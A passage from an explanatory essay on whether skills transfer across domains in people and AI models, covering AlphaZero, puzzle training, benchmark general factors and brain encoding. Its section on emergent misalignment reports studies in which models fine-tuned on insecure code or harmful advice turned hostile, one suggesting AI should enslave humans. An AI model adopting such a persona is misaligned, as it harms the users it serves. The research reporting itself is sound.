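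Students using teaching software learned at similar rates, which is hard to reconcile with the eightfold difference in chess players' hours to mastery. The software gives students well-chosen exercises and immediate feedback, whereas chess players choose their own practice and estimate its length from memory. Small differences in rate might also add up over thousands of hours, and a few attempts at a school exercise may be a poor guide to how long mastery takes.

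Similar learning rates suggest that some people know more than others mostly because they have had more opportunity to learn, which favors time as the explanation for those differences. But this doesn't settle whether machinery limits everyone. If no human brain can carry much from chess to algebra, comparing fast and slow learners won't reveal that limit, because they share it.

### One algorithm, three games

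With machines, researchers can vary the training time and keep the learning procedure the same. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, began with a network whose weights were random. Given a position, the network estimates a probability for each move, p, and the likely result of the game, v. Before each move in training, the program simulates 800 continuations, favoring moves that look promising or that it has tried less often. This search yields an improved set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z (−1, 0 or 1), training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

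l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term improves the prediction of the result, the second moves the network's choices toward those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The program knows the rules and uses them to encode positions and moves, but it has no human games or advice about strategy. Only the amount of random exploration was set differently for different games.

The table shows the training for each game and the results of 100-game matches against leading programs.

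| Game | Training games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. At an hour per game, a person would need about 150 lifetimes, each with 292,000 waking hours, to play as many. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

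But Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game. Each started from random weights and trained for the equivalent of at least 70 human lifetimes, and nothing passed from one game to another. The version that beat Stockfish at chess could not play Go. The results show that one kind of learner can master any of the three games, and the honeybee's associative learning was general in the same sense. They leave open whether a single learner could hold all three games, or whether learning chess first would have shortened its training in shogi.

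### What a model with many skills shows

A language model stores knowledge of tax law, organic chemistry and French poetry in a single set of weights. Unlike AlphaZero, it is evidence that one network of fixed size can store enough to be good at many fields. But developers choose the network's size, and they mix the subjects during training, which reduces interference. A person can't enlarge her brain, and she usually learns her fields one after another.

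The model and the person differ in machinery as well as reading time, so comparing them can't show that people would be just as broad if they had 86,000 years to read. To show that time alone held people back, we would need someone like the imagined woman who has read every library, with a human brain and unlimited years.

The model's breadth also does not show that learning one field helped with another. The model had practice in all of them, and the tax-law estimate suggests that it had plenty even in small ones. It may be as narrow as a human expert in each field and merely have more fields. If so, it would remain weak in any specialty that its developers left out of the data, however many others they included.

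### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A researcher could test for a storage limit by giving a network a fixed amount of training in each field and adding more fields. If performance in the earlier fields falls, and a larger network trained on the same material does not lose as much, storage was the limit. Training on a mixture of all the fields from the start would help distinguish a shortage of storage from forgetting caused by learning them in sequence.

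For reuse, the researcher has to leave a field out and then measure how much practice it takes to learn it:

s = 1 − (practice needed after other fields) / (practice needed from scratch)

AlphaZero overtook Elmo at shogi after about 110,000 training steps from random weights. Suppose a researcher took the network trained on chess, adapted its inputs and outputs to shogi, and continued training. If it overtook Elmo after 55,000 steps, s would be 0.5. If it took 110,000 steps, s would be zero. More steps than that would mean that training on chess had slowed its learning of shogi, much as training on digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing in Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed network.

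The same measurement is much harder in people, because those who take up a second profession choose one they expect to be good at. An army language school that assigned recruits to languages at random would reduce this problem. It could compare how many hours Arabic takes a recruit who has already learned Korean and one who has learned neither language, then retest the first recruit's Korean. If she needed fewer hours, that would be evidence that she reused what she had learned. If both needed the same number of hours and her Korean was intact, that would mean she could keep adding languages for as long as she had time, with each taking her as many hours as it would take a beginner.

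## Transfer measured directly in trained networks

Researchers can measure how far a model's training carries over by training it on one kind of task and testing it on another, so they don't have to infer it from studies of people. Some of these experiments have found much wider transfer than the human training studies did, and others have found almost none.

### From logic puzzles to mathematics

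Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a language model on puzzles and tested it on competition mathematics. They started with an open model of 7 billion weights that had learned some mathematics in pretraining and early fine-tuning but had not been trained with reinforcement learning. They used four kinds of puzzle, including Bridges, in which the player connects numbered islands so that each has the number of bridges shown on it.

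The training had two stages, and neither included any mathematics problems:

1. Fine-tuning on worked puzzle solutions. A stronger model from the company DeepSeek wrote the solutions, and a program discarded those with wrong answers.
2. Reinforcement learning on the same kinds of puzzle, with full reward for a correct board and partial reward for a partly correct one.

They ran the second stage twice from the same starting point, once with the plain reward and once with an added novelty bonus for correct solutions that the model would have been unlikely to write before reinforcement learning began.

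The main test was 100 very hard olympiad problems, and the model tried each one 32 times. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded and how often at least one of the 32 did. It also gives results for the 2025 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students.

| Training so far | Olympiad, one attempt | Olympiad, any of 32 | AIME, one attempt | AIME, any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
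| None | 1.5% | 16% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Worked puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23% | 27.0% | 73% |
| Plain reinforcement learning added | 2.8% | 29% | 29.6% | 75% |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty bonus added | 3.2% | 36% | 28.5% | 77% |

The any-of-32 score on the olympiad problems more than doubled, but a single attempt still failed about 97% of the time. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 32 is

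1 − (1 − p)³²

The chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct is 15% when p, the chance of success on each attempt, is 0.5%. It is 62% when p is 3% and 99% when p is 15%. The score therefore rises steeply when a nearly impossible problem becomes slightly easier, and barely changes when the model goes from solving a problem occasionally to solving it every time. Maniparambil and colleagues chose it to find out whether training brought new problems within reach. That is a reasonable question, but a user with 32 different answers usually can't tell which one is right.

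Variety also raises the score. After the worked solutions alone, 86 of the 3,200 olympiad attempts were correct. After the full training with the novelty bonus, 104 were correct, and they covered 36 problems instead of 23. One of the added problems asked for the angle between two lines in a tetrahedron. The correct answer was the acute angle, but the model trained with the plain reward often gave the obtuse one. The model trained with the bonus made the same calculation, expressed doubt about the result three times, and then chose the acute angle because that seemed to be the convention.

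The advantage of the novelty bonus over plain reinforcement learning is also uncertain. The bonus run solved 16 problems that the plain run missed, and the plain run solved 9 that the bonus run missed. Two equally good models would differ at least this much about 23% of the time. The reported results also favor the bonus run because they come from the training step where it did best on mathematics. The evidence for an overall gain from puzzles is stronger. Maniparambil and colleagues count 29 problems that only the final model solved and 5 that only the starting model solved, although this net gain of 24 differs slightly from the gain of 20 in their main results.

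### What carried over

To see what had changed, Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label each stretch of the model's reasoning by type, such as planning, computing, checking, forming a hypothesis or backtracking. On the olympiad problems, the starting model averaged 2.8 labeled stretches per answer. After training on the worked puzzle solutions, it averaged 19.6, and the average number of checks rose from 0.1 to 4.0.

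The model first wrote short answers, then learned to copy a stronger model that worked slowly and checked its results. This copying produced nearly all the gain on the AIME, and the puzzles may have been incidental. The researchers had no equivalent of an active control group, such as a copy of the model fine-tuned on the DeepSeek model's long solutions to problems in law or history. If that copy had improved as much, the transfer would have come from the style of the solutions and not from anything about puzzles.

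Plain reinforcement learning lengthened the stretches of computing and checking but cut hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The novelty bonus restored the backtracking. Maniparambil and colleagues think this explains the extra problems that the bonus run solved, but only 3 of the 24 successful attempts at those problems combined a hypothesis with nearby backtracking. That was still a higher rate than in failures (8 of 488).

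Earlier work found smaller effects. In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on seven puzzles, including Sudoku, and raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 44.5% to 48.2%. More than half of that rise came from one benchmark, based on China's university entrance examination, where accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. Accuracy fell slightly on three of the others. Training on all seven puzzles raised the average more than training on any single puzzle, which changed it by between −0.6 and +2.3 points.

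According to Maniparambil and colleagues, the Enigmata project trained on 36 kinds of puzzle but included mathematics problems in both the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning, so any improvement in mathematics could have come from those problems rather than the puzzles. Another project, Logic-RL, trained only on puzzles but mostly scored single attempts on tests no harder than the AIME.

Transfer also depends on its direction. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports training a model with 4 billion weights by reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Every kind of training improved the model's mathematics, with puzzles improving it least. Training on logic raised the logic score from 21% to 98%, while training on mathematics raised it only to 30%. Mathematics and logic training each raised the puzzle score by less than four points, to about 6%. The model had not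 previously been trained to follow instructions, so some of the gains may come from learning how to present an answer.

### Puzzle training and brain training

The human training programs barely improved distant abilities when the control group also had something engaging to do. Puzzle training tripled the model's single-attempt score on the AIME, a much larger effect, but the model also got far more training. The main version took 15 steps of reinforcement learning, with 128 puzzles per step and eight attempts at each, or 15,360 attempts in total. At roughly 25,000 tokens per attempt, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 19,000 hours to read them all. Working-memory trainees typically practise for tens of hours.

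The learners also started from different places. A schoolchild who plays chess already checks her sums, or at least has teachers who tell her to. The starting model had a good deal of mathematical knowledge but hardly any habit of checking, so almost any training that taught it to work carefully could help it use ability it already had. This kind of gain should mostly happen once. Consistent with this, the any-of-32 score on AIME rose 39 points after the worked solutions and at most 4 more after reinforcement learning. Puzzles should therefore help less in a model that already reasons at length.

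The human result and the network result are therefore compatible, since fine-tuning can change how a model uses everything it learned in pretraining.

### From insecure code to bad character

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in unintended ways. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) summarizes a paper in *Nature* by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks so that it would write code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. One of its suggestions was that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

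The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. On a list of 48 questions that they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, as Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). As a control, Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on nearly identical flawed code presented as material for a security course, and it mostly stayed well behaved. The broad change must therefore have depended on what the examples implied about the writer's intentions.

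The effect also occurs outside code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to 17–35% of general questions, compared with at most 0.4% for copies fine-tuned on good advice in the same fields.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that a single misalignment rate can be misleading, because it depends on which questions the researchers ask and which model grades the answers, and because a model that has only become less competent may look malicious. They tested eight models across 13 fine-tuning datasets, using 3,202 items that covered eight kinds of bad behavior, and left out items from the same field as the fine-tuning. Models with nearly the same overall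 rate often misbehaved in quite different ways. Copies fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no change.

Surface features of the data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths matched, models could go back and forth between good and bad behavior. Nadaf's own results also call for caution. His 14-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the security-course version. In the original experiment, the insecure code had produced more misalignment than the security-course version.

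### Why one bad lesson spreads

The leading explanation in 2026 is that a model learns many characters, or personas, in pretraining, because its training text includes the words of doctors, liars, comic-book villains and many others. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens a harmful persona that the model already had. The model uses that persona on every subject, so its behavior changes on all of them.

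Vetter and colleagues tested this in the four models using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal vectors into many directions that are each active on only a few inputs. Misaligned fine-tuning made some of these directions more active, including ones linked to sarcasm, manipulation and requests for an "uncensored" assistant. When they added single directions to the vectors of well-behaved models, the models gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Random directions from the same pool had almost no effect. Subtracting a direction from a misaligned model reduced its rate of misaligned answers to about 1% in the best cases.

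Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. He had a model read identical answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. The difference between the internal vectors gave him a small set of directions that were largely the same across four unrelated subjects. When he removed those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to a model that had received no bad data produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

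Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so we can't tell whether Nadaf blocked the spread of the lesson or the lesson itself. The result from adding the directions doesn't have this problem. In a further experiment, the same amount of bad data caused more misalignment when he spread it over four subjects than when it came from one. This favors the persona explanation, because bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a bad adviser than bad advice on one.

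It's less clear that the personas come from pretraining. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the harmful directions and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on them did. The documents came from a public collection, used as a substitute because the developers have not disclosed the real training data. Nadaf's model had already gone through instruction training, so its personas could have formed then. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) come closer to an answer in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where they found that the internal activity of the purely pretrained version of a model could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after narrow fine-tuning.

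Another explanation is that training produces harmful behavior in general more easily than harmful behavior in one field. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) attributes this argument to Soligo and colleagues, and criticizes explanations that depend on researchers' subjective interpretation of a model's internal directions. Soligo and colleagues' argument may be compatible with the persona explanation, since a ready-made persona might make the general change easier. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause still contested because each account rests on a different mixture of models and data.

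### Do people change in the same way?

The human training studies provide no evidence on this, because they tested memory, reasoning and school subjects, not character. The closest equivalent would be to give apprentice electricians 6,000 lessons in dangerous wiring and see whether they became cruel to their friends, and nobody could ethically run that experiment.

There is milder evidence that a narrow act can change how people behave elsewhere. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had someone ask Californian householders for a small favor, such as signing a petition to keep the state beautiful. Two weeks later a different person asked them to put a large safe-driving sign on their lawn. Nearly half agreed, compared with fewer than one in five of those who had not received the first request. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favor may begin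 to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things. Later studies of this technique usually found smaller effects.

This resembles the persona explanation because in both, a specific act changes a general idea of who is acting. But a householder who agrees to put up a sign hasn't acquired a new personality. A person's sense of who she is rests on decades of memories, and signing one petition, or even working for a year in a dishonest firm, adds only a little to them. A pretrained model can continue text by almost any author, and developers train it to act as a helpful assistant only afterwards. A few thousand examples could plausibly shift a model from one character to another more easily than they could shift a person, though no experiment has compared the two.

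For forecasters, the result complicates the dispute about whether capabilities generalize further than alignment. Fine-tuning changed the models' apparent values on questions far from the training data, so values can generalize widely, but the values that spread in this case were undesirable.

### Sutskever's claim

In the November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. Patel split this into two claims, that models need far more data than people to learn the same thing and that they are harder to teach. A researcher can learn by watching a mentor work, for example, while a model needs a carefully designed series of tasks with answers that a program can check.

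Sutskever's main example was driving. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours and can sense how badly she is doing without a teacher to score her. He conceded that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but argued that it had no time to prepare them for mathematics or programming, so people's ability to learn those suggests that they have a better general method of learning. This conclusion may not follow, because mathematics could rely on older abilities such as judging quantity and space. He also said that a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and would avoid some of the mistakes that models make.

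Sutskever's comparison of a student with 10,000 hours of contest practice and one with 100 implies that heavy practice in one field makes a learner narrow. He suspected, half seriously, that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded, and the experiments support this in one respect: the plain run on puzzles made the model less likely to try another approach. But intensive practice did not prevent transfer. As the second student would, the model that reached 98% on logic also improved outside its training, from 8% to 21.5% on a science test, a larger gain than mathematics training produced.

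### Games without instructions

A fairer test of the claim uses tasks that are unfamiliar to both people and models, as the ARC-AGI tests aim to do. In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. By 2026, the best models scored about 98% on it. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal.

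The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people solved every game, while the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. That fits Sutskever's claim about as well as any result could. But the Foundation measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. These figures come from its Standard harness, software that connects every developer's model to the games in the same way. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context.

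"Dramatically worse" was a fair description of performance on these games in March 2026 but no longer was by September. The gap between Astra's two scores also suggests that much of its remaining weakness was in keeping track of what it had already seen. People can do this without special software, but failing at it is different from failing to work out an unfamiliar rule.

The scores do not show how the models improved. Between March and September the developers changed models, which also changed the training data and probably the methods. A developer might have trained its model on thousands of invented games of the same general kind. The model couldn't have memorized the test games, because the Foundation keeps them out of the public set, but its success on them would be near transfer. Someone who solves the games in her first hour has had no such practice, although she has probably played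 other video games.

The part of his claim about learning from little experience also hasn't been refuted. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a finished model can work out a new game by playing it. It doesn't show that the model was trained on as little experience as a child gets, or that it could learn to drive in ten hours.

### What pretraining accounts for

Network transfer was wider than human transfer when fine-tuning changed something the model uses on many tasks, such as how carefully it works or which character it adopts. It was narrower when the model had to use a specific fact or skill it had just learned. Fine-tuned models failed to reverse simple facts and rarely combined two new ones, and practice in mathematics barely helped with unfamiliar puzzles. People also find some of these tasks hard, but an adult who learns that a friend has married the mayor can usually say who the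 mayor married.

Pretraining offers one explanation for these results. It stores a great deal of knowledge and many ways of behaving, and later training can bring out any of them. The 7-billion-weight model already had the mathematics it needed for some olympiad problems, so better habits were enough. It scored 0% on all four puzzles before training and needed puzzle practice to improve. On this view, practice on task A helps with a distant task B mainly when pretraining has already supplied most of what B requires.

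The explanation fits the puzzle results better than the other results. It doesn't explain why training on bad examples strengthens a villain persona instead of a careless programmer persona, or why documents about villains had less effect than questions and answers based on them. It also leaves open whether fine-tuning can build a general skill that pretraining did not supply. The ARC-AGI-3 scores might be an example, but nobody outside the companies knows enough about the training to say.

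A direct test would be to pretrain two models, one of them on text without mathematics, give both the same puzzle training, and compare their progress on the AIME. The explanation predicts that the puzzles would help the model without mathematics very little. If the puzzles helped it nearly as much as they helped the other model, per hour of later mathematics lessons, they would have taught it something new about how to learn. Researchers have begun a similar test of the persona explanation by checking whether filtering pretraining text makes later models better behaved.

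## Correlated abilities in people and in models

Few researchers have trained a model on one kind of task and measured the effect on a distant one. Benchmark scores are far more common because developers test nearly every model they release on the same standard sets of questions. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, which can look like evidence that training in each subject helped with the rest.

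People's test scores show the same pattern. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for a set of tests that all correlate positively with one another. Spearman proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explains this. Researchers now use "general factor" to mean the one number per person that best summarizes what the tests have in common.

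### Extracting a factor

Suppose 500 adults take three tests, and their scores correlate as shown below. A correlation of 1 would mean that each score determines the other exactly, and 0 would mean that neither helps predict the other.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Puzzles | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

All three correlations are positive, so this is a positive manifold. To extract one factor:

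1. Express each score as standard deviations above or below that test's average. Each test now has a variance of 1, and the three together have 3.
2. Find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or bigger weights would always win. Here the best sum is G = 0.61 × vocabulary + 0.58 × arithmetic + 0.54 × puzzles.
3. Work out the variance of G, which is 1 + 2(0.61 × 0.58 × 0.6 + 0.61 × 0.54 × 0.5 + 0.58 × 0.54 × 0.4), or about 2.0.

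G therefore accounts for 2.0 of the 3 units of variance, and a researcher would report that it "explains" 67%. This means that someone who knew only each person's G could reconstruct two thirds of the variation in the scores, not that G causes anything. Even if the tests were unrelated, the best sum would explain 33%, since each test has a third of the total variance. With ten tests, the minimum would be 10%.

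G is a principal component. Another method, factor analysis, allows for variation specific to each test, from luck or odd questions, and counts only the variation the tests share. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.87, 0.69 and 0.58 reproduce the table. The factor accounts for 52% of the variation in scores, the average of the squared loadings, compared with 67% for the principal component.

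### Why people's scores correlate

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's test scores. General factors from quite different sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95, and they predict education, job performance and health. Psychologists disagree about what produces these regularities, though few dispute that they exist.

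Spearman thought scores on the tests had a common cause, a kind of mental energy. Later candidates for this cause include the speed or efficiency of neurons and a network linking the frontal and parietal areas of the brain. On this view, someone with more of the common resource does better at everything that draws on it.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate because the tests use some of the same mental processes, even if no single ability affects them all. If the mind has 100 independent processes and each test uses 60 of them, picked at random, two tests will share about 36 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Process overlap theory, from 2016, is based on a similar idea.

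Van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary follows her arithmetic lessons better, and the arithmetic helps her with puzzles. Abilities that started out unrelated become correlated by adulthood.

These explanations imply different things about transfer. If abilities help one another grow, some transfer must occur between them during childhood, which is consistent with the broad gains from schooling. If tests sample overlapping processes, practice should help only with tasks that use the practised processes, much as Thorndike and Woodworth thought. If the abilities have a common cause, practising one test may not change that cause. For example, a person can learn to solve puzzles faster without her neurons changing speed.

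People have a strong general factor, yet they showed almost no far transfer in the training experiments. A strong general factor in language models is therefore compatible with the narrow prediction that training in one domain does little for the others.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on twelve tests, after removing redundant models from a list of 3,862. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one factor explained 66% of the variance. They had hoped to separate abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems and knowledge of particular subjects, but no statistical model with those divisions fitted the data acceptably. They concluded that the factor reflects achievement, meaning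 what the language models have learned, rather than intelligence.

Later studies found much the same. Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance, with every benchmark loading above 0.76. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) used data on 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from a benchmark of puzzles and language problems. Every pair of tasks correlated positively, with coefficients from 0.11 to 0.93.

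An earlier study by Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors instead of one, for language modeling, reasoning and comprehension. It covered only 29 models and 27 tasks, and the fit was below the usual standard. The number of factors also depends on choices in the analysis. When Kearns analyzed raw accuracies, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors jointly explained. When he rescaled the same accuracies so that a rise from 90% to 95% counted for more than a rise from 50% to 55%, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%.

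Krakauer's result is the most striking, and it has the least data behind it. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks. In those 19, the first component explained 90% of the variance. That figure isn't comparable with Ilić and Gignac's 66%, because he used principal components and they used factor analysis. With K tests and an average correlation of r, the first component explains roughly

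(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the variance. For Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests this gives (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12, or about 75%.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He divided the models by release date and analyzed each group on four benchmarks.

| Released | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
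| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall to specialization, as some developers trained models to reason at length and others concentrated on code or tools. That is plausible, but these groups are too small to show it. When he shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component reached 64% about one time in twenty, and with four models this would happen by chance more often. The earlier drop is also uncertain, because a single correlation of 0.90 in eight models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.98, which includes 0.73. Krakauer calls the results provisional, and no second factor passed his significance test.

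He also subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as evidence that gains in one skill come at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself makes correlations negative. It forces the weighted sum of a model's five residual scores to be zero, so with equal weights and variances the average correlation must be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

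The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic still correlated with writing code (0.53). The second correlation fits the finding that arithmetic and code use some of the same specialized neurons.

### What raises every score at once

People in a study of intelligence differ in their genes, schooling and health, but their brains are roughly similar in size and have the same basic design. The models in Burnell and colleagues' sample ranged from 410 million to 530 billion weights, a factor of about 1,300. Larger models also tend to train on more text with more computation, and each of these improves performance on almost any test.

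Release date has a similar effect, because developers learn from one another and later models are better at nearly everything. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. When he removed this trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

Model size also explains part of the factor. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Ilić and Gignac's factor correlated with the number of weights at about 0.6, so size would account for 36% of its variance. Kearns puts the share at 25%. In his own data, removing the effect of size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

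Models' abilities remain substantially correlated after adjusting for date or size. This might reflect a common ability, but the adjustments are also incomplete. Two models with the same number of weights can differ greatly in how much text they trained on, how carefully developers chose it, and how much fine-tuning followed.

Kearns adds that models are not a population in the way people are. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, so a model that is good at law and terrible at arithmetic may never reach a leaderboard. Developers also know the popular benchmarks and try to do well on all of them. If a sample included AlphaZero and a few translation programs, the correlations would be much weaker. The positive manifold in models therefore partly reflects what developers set out to build.

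Benchmarks may also overlap in the skills they test. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, observes that psychologists usually build a test around a defined trait they believe causes the answers, whereas benchmark authors mostly gather very many questions to cover a field. Benchmarks in law and biology may both reward careful reading and elimination of bad options. If so, Thomson's explanation applies to models as well.

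### Correlation without transfer

The general factor describes differences between learners, while transfer is a change within one learner. Suppose a model's score in each subject depends only on how many pages it has read on that subject, so there is no transfer. Three developers with different budgets each train a model on equal amounts of law and mathematics, and one later trains a copy of the medium model on two million more pages of law. Across the three original models, scores in law and mathematics rise together, but the extra pages raise only the copy's law score.

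| Model | Pages of law | Pages of mathematics | Law score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 million | 1 million | 40 | 30 |
| Medium | 2 million | 2 million | 50 | 40 |
| Large | 4 million | 4 million | 60 | 50 |
| Medium, with extra law | 4 million | 2 million | 60 | 40 |

Law and mathematics scores correlate perfectly across the small, medium and large models, and one factor explains 100% of the variance. But the extra law training raised the law score by 10 points without raising the mathematics score, so the correlation does not show that the models have a single general ability.

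Transfer can also occur without changing the correlations between benchmarks. If every developer gave its model the same puzzle training, and this raised every mathematics score by 10 points, the training would have transferred to mathematics. The correlations would stay the same because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the differences between models.

Abilities are correlated in real models partly because training budgets differ, and transfer during pretraining may well explain some of the remaining correlation. Benchmark scores can't show how much, because each model is trained on all the subjects together in a single pretraining run.

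### What the factor predicts about a new model

Forecasters can still use the correlations. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.73, a new model that scores one standard deviation above average on the first should score about 0.73 standard deviations above average on the second. The prediction is imprecise, since the remaining uncertainty is √(1 − 0.73²), or about 0.68 standard deviations, only a third less than with no information. Averaging scores across many benchmarks gives a better estimate.

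Kearns tested predictions of this kind. He left out one of the 19 tasks and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He learned how those abilities related to scores on the missing task from the 80% of models that did worst on it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with factors, 1.47 with principal components, and 3.56 with the number of weights alone. The difference between factors and principal components could be chance, but scores on other tasks evidently predict a model's performance better than its size does. Errors on individual tasks ranged from 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins to 5.88 for working out when someone was free to do something.

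The prediction is least reliable for tasks unlike those in the benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave about ten models a test that requires completing a pattern of shapes in an image. Scores were almost unrelated to the models' average on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09). *One Capability or Many?* describes a 2026 study of ten models on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic work tasks. In most comparisons, benchmarks written for particular occupations predicted the GDPval results at least as well as general benchmarks did.

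Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring a model's generality as its average performance over a broad range of tasks, without assuming that an underlying ability explains that performance. They also found that models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles were a poor guide to which models users preferred. Their measure is a sensible summary of what a model can do now. However, an average over tested tasks gives no reason to expect success on an untested one unless the tasks are related, so a forecaster still needs the correlations between tasks.

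She also cannot use them to predict the effect of further training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model heavily on code and its coding score rises by one standard deviation. The correlation of 0.73 would suggest that its law score has risen too, but that figure comes from models whose developers improved everything at once. This developer improved only the coding, so the law score may not have moved.

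## Does similarity between brains and language models justify the inference?

Some neuroscience results comparing language models with brains seem to support the sharing premise more directly. When a person hears a story and a language model reads it, researchers can partly predict the person's brain activity from the model's internal vectors. If brains and models end up in similar internal states, perhaps their differences in data, inheritance and plasticity don't matter much, and findings about human transfer apply to models. This argument depends on what the measurements capture and whether that is relevant to transfer.

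### Predicting brain activity from a model's activity

An encoding model is a simple formula that predicts recorded brain activity from a model's internal activity. Many of the recordings come from fMRI, a scanning method that tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, followed the usual steps:

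1. Show a person between 720 and 1,080 items, such as sentences, and record each voxel's response to each one.
2. Give the language model the same items and save its internal vector for each.
3. For each voxel, use 80% of the items to find the weights w that best turn the model's vectors into the voxel's responses.
4. Predict the responses to the other 20% and correlate the predictions with the recordings. Repeat until every item has had a turn in the test.

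In the third step, "best" means making this sum as small as possible:

‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖²

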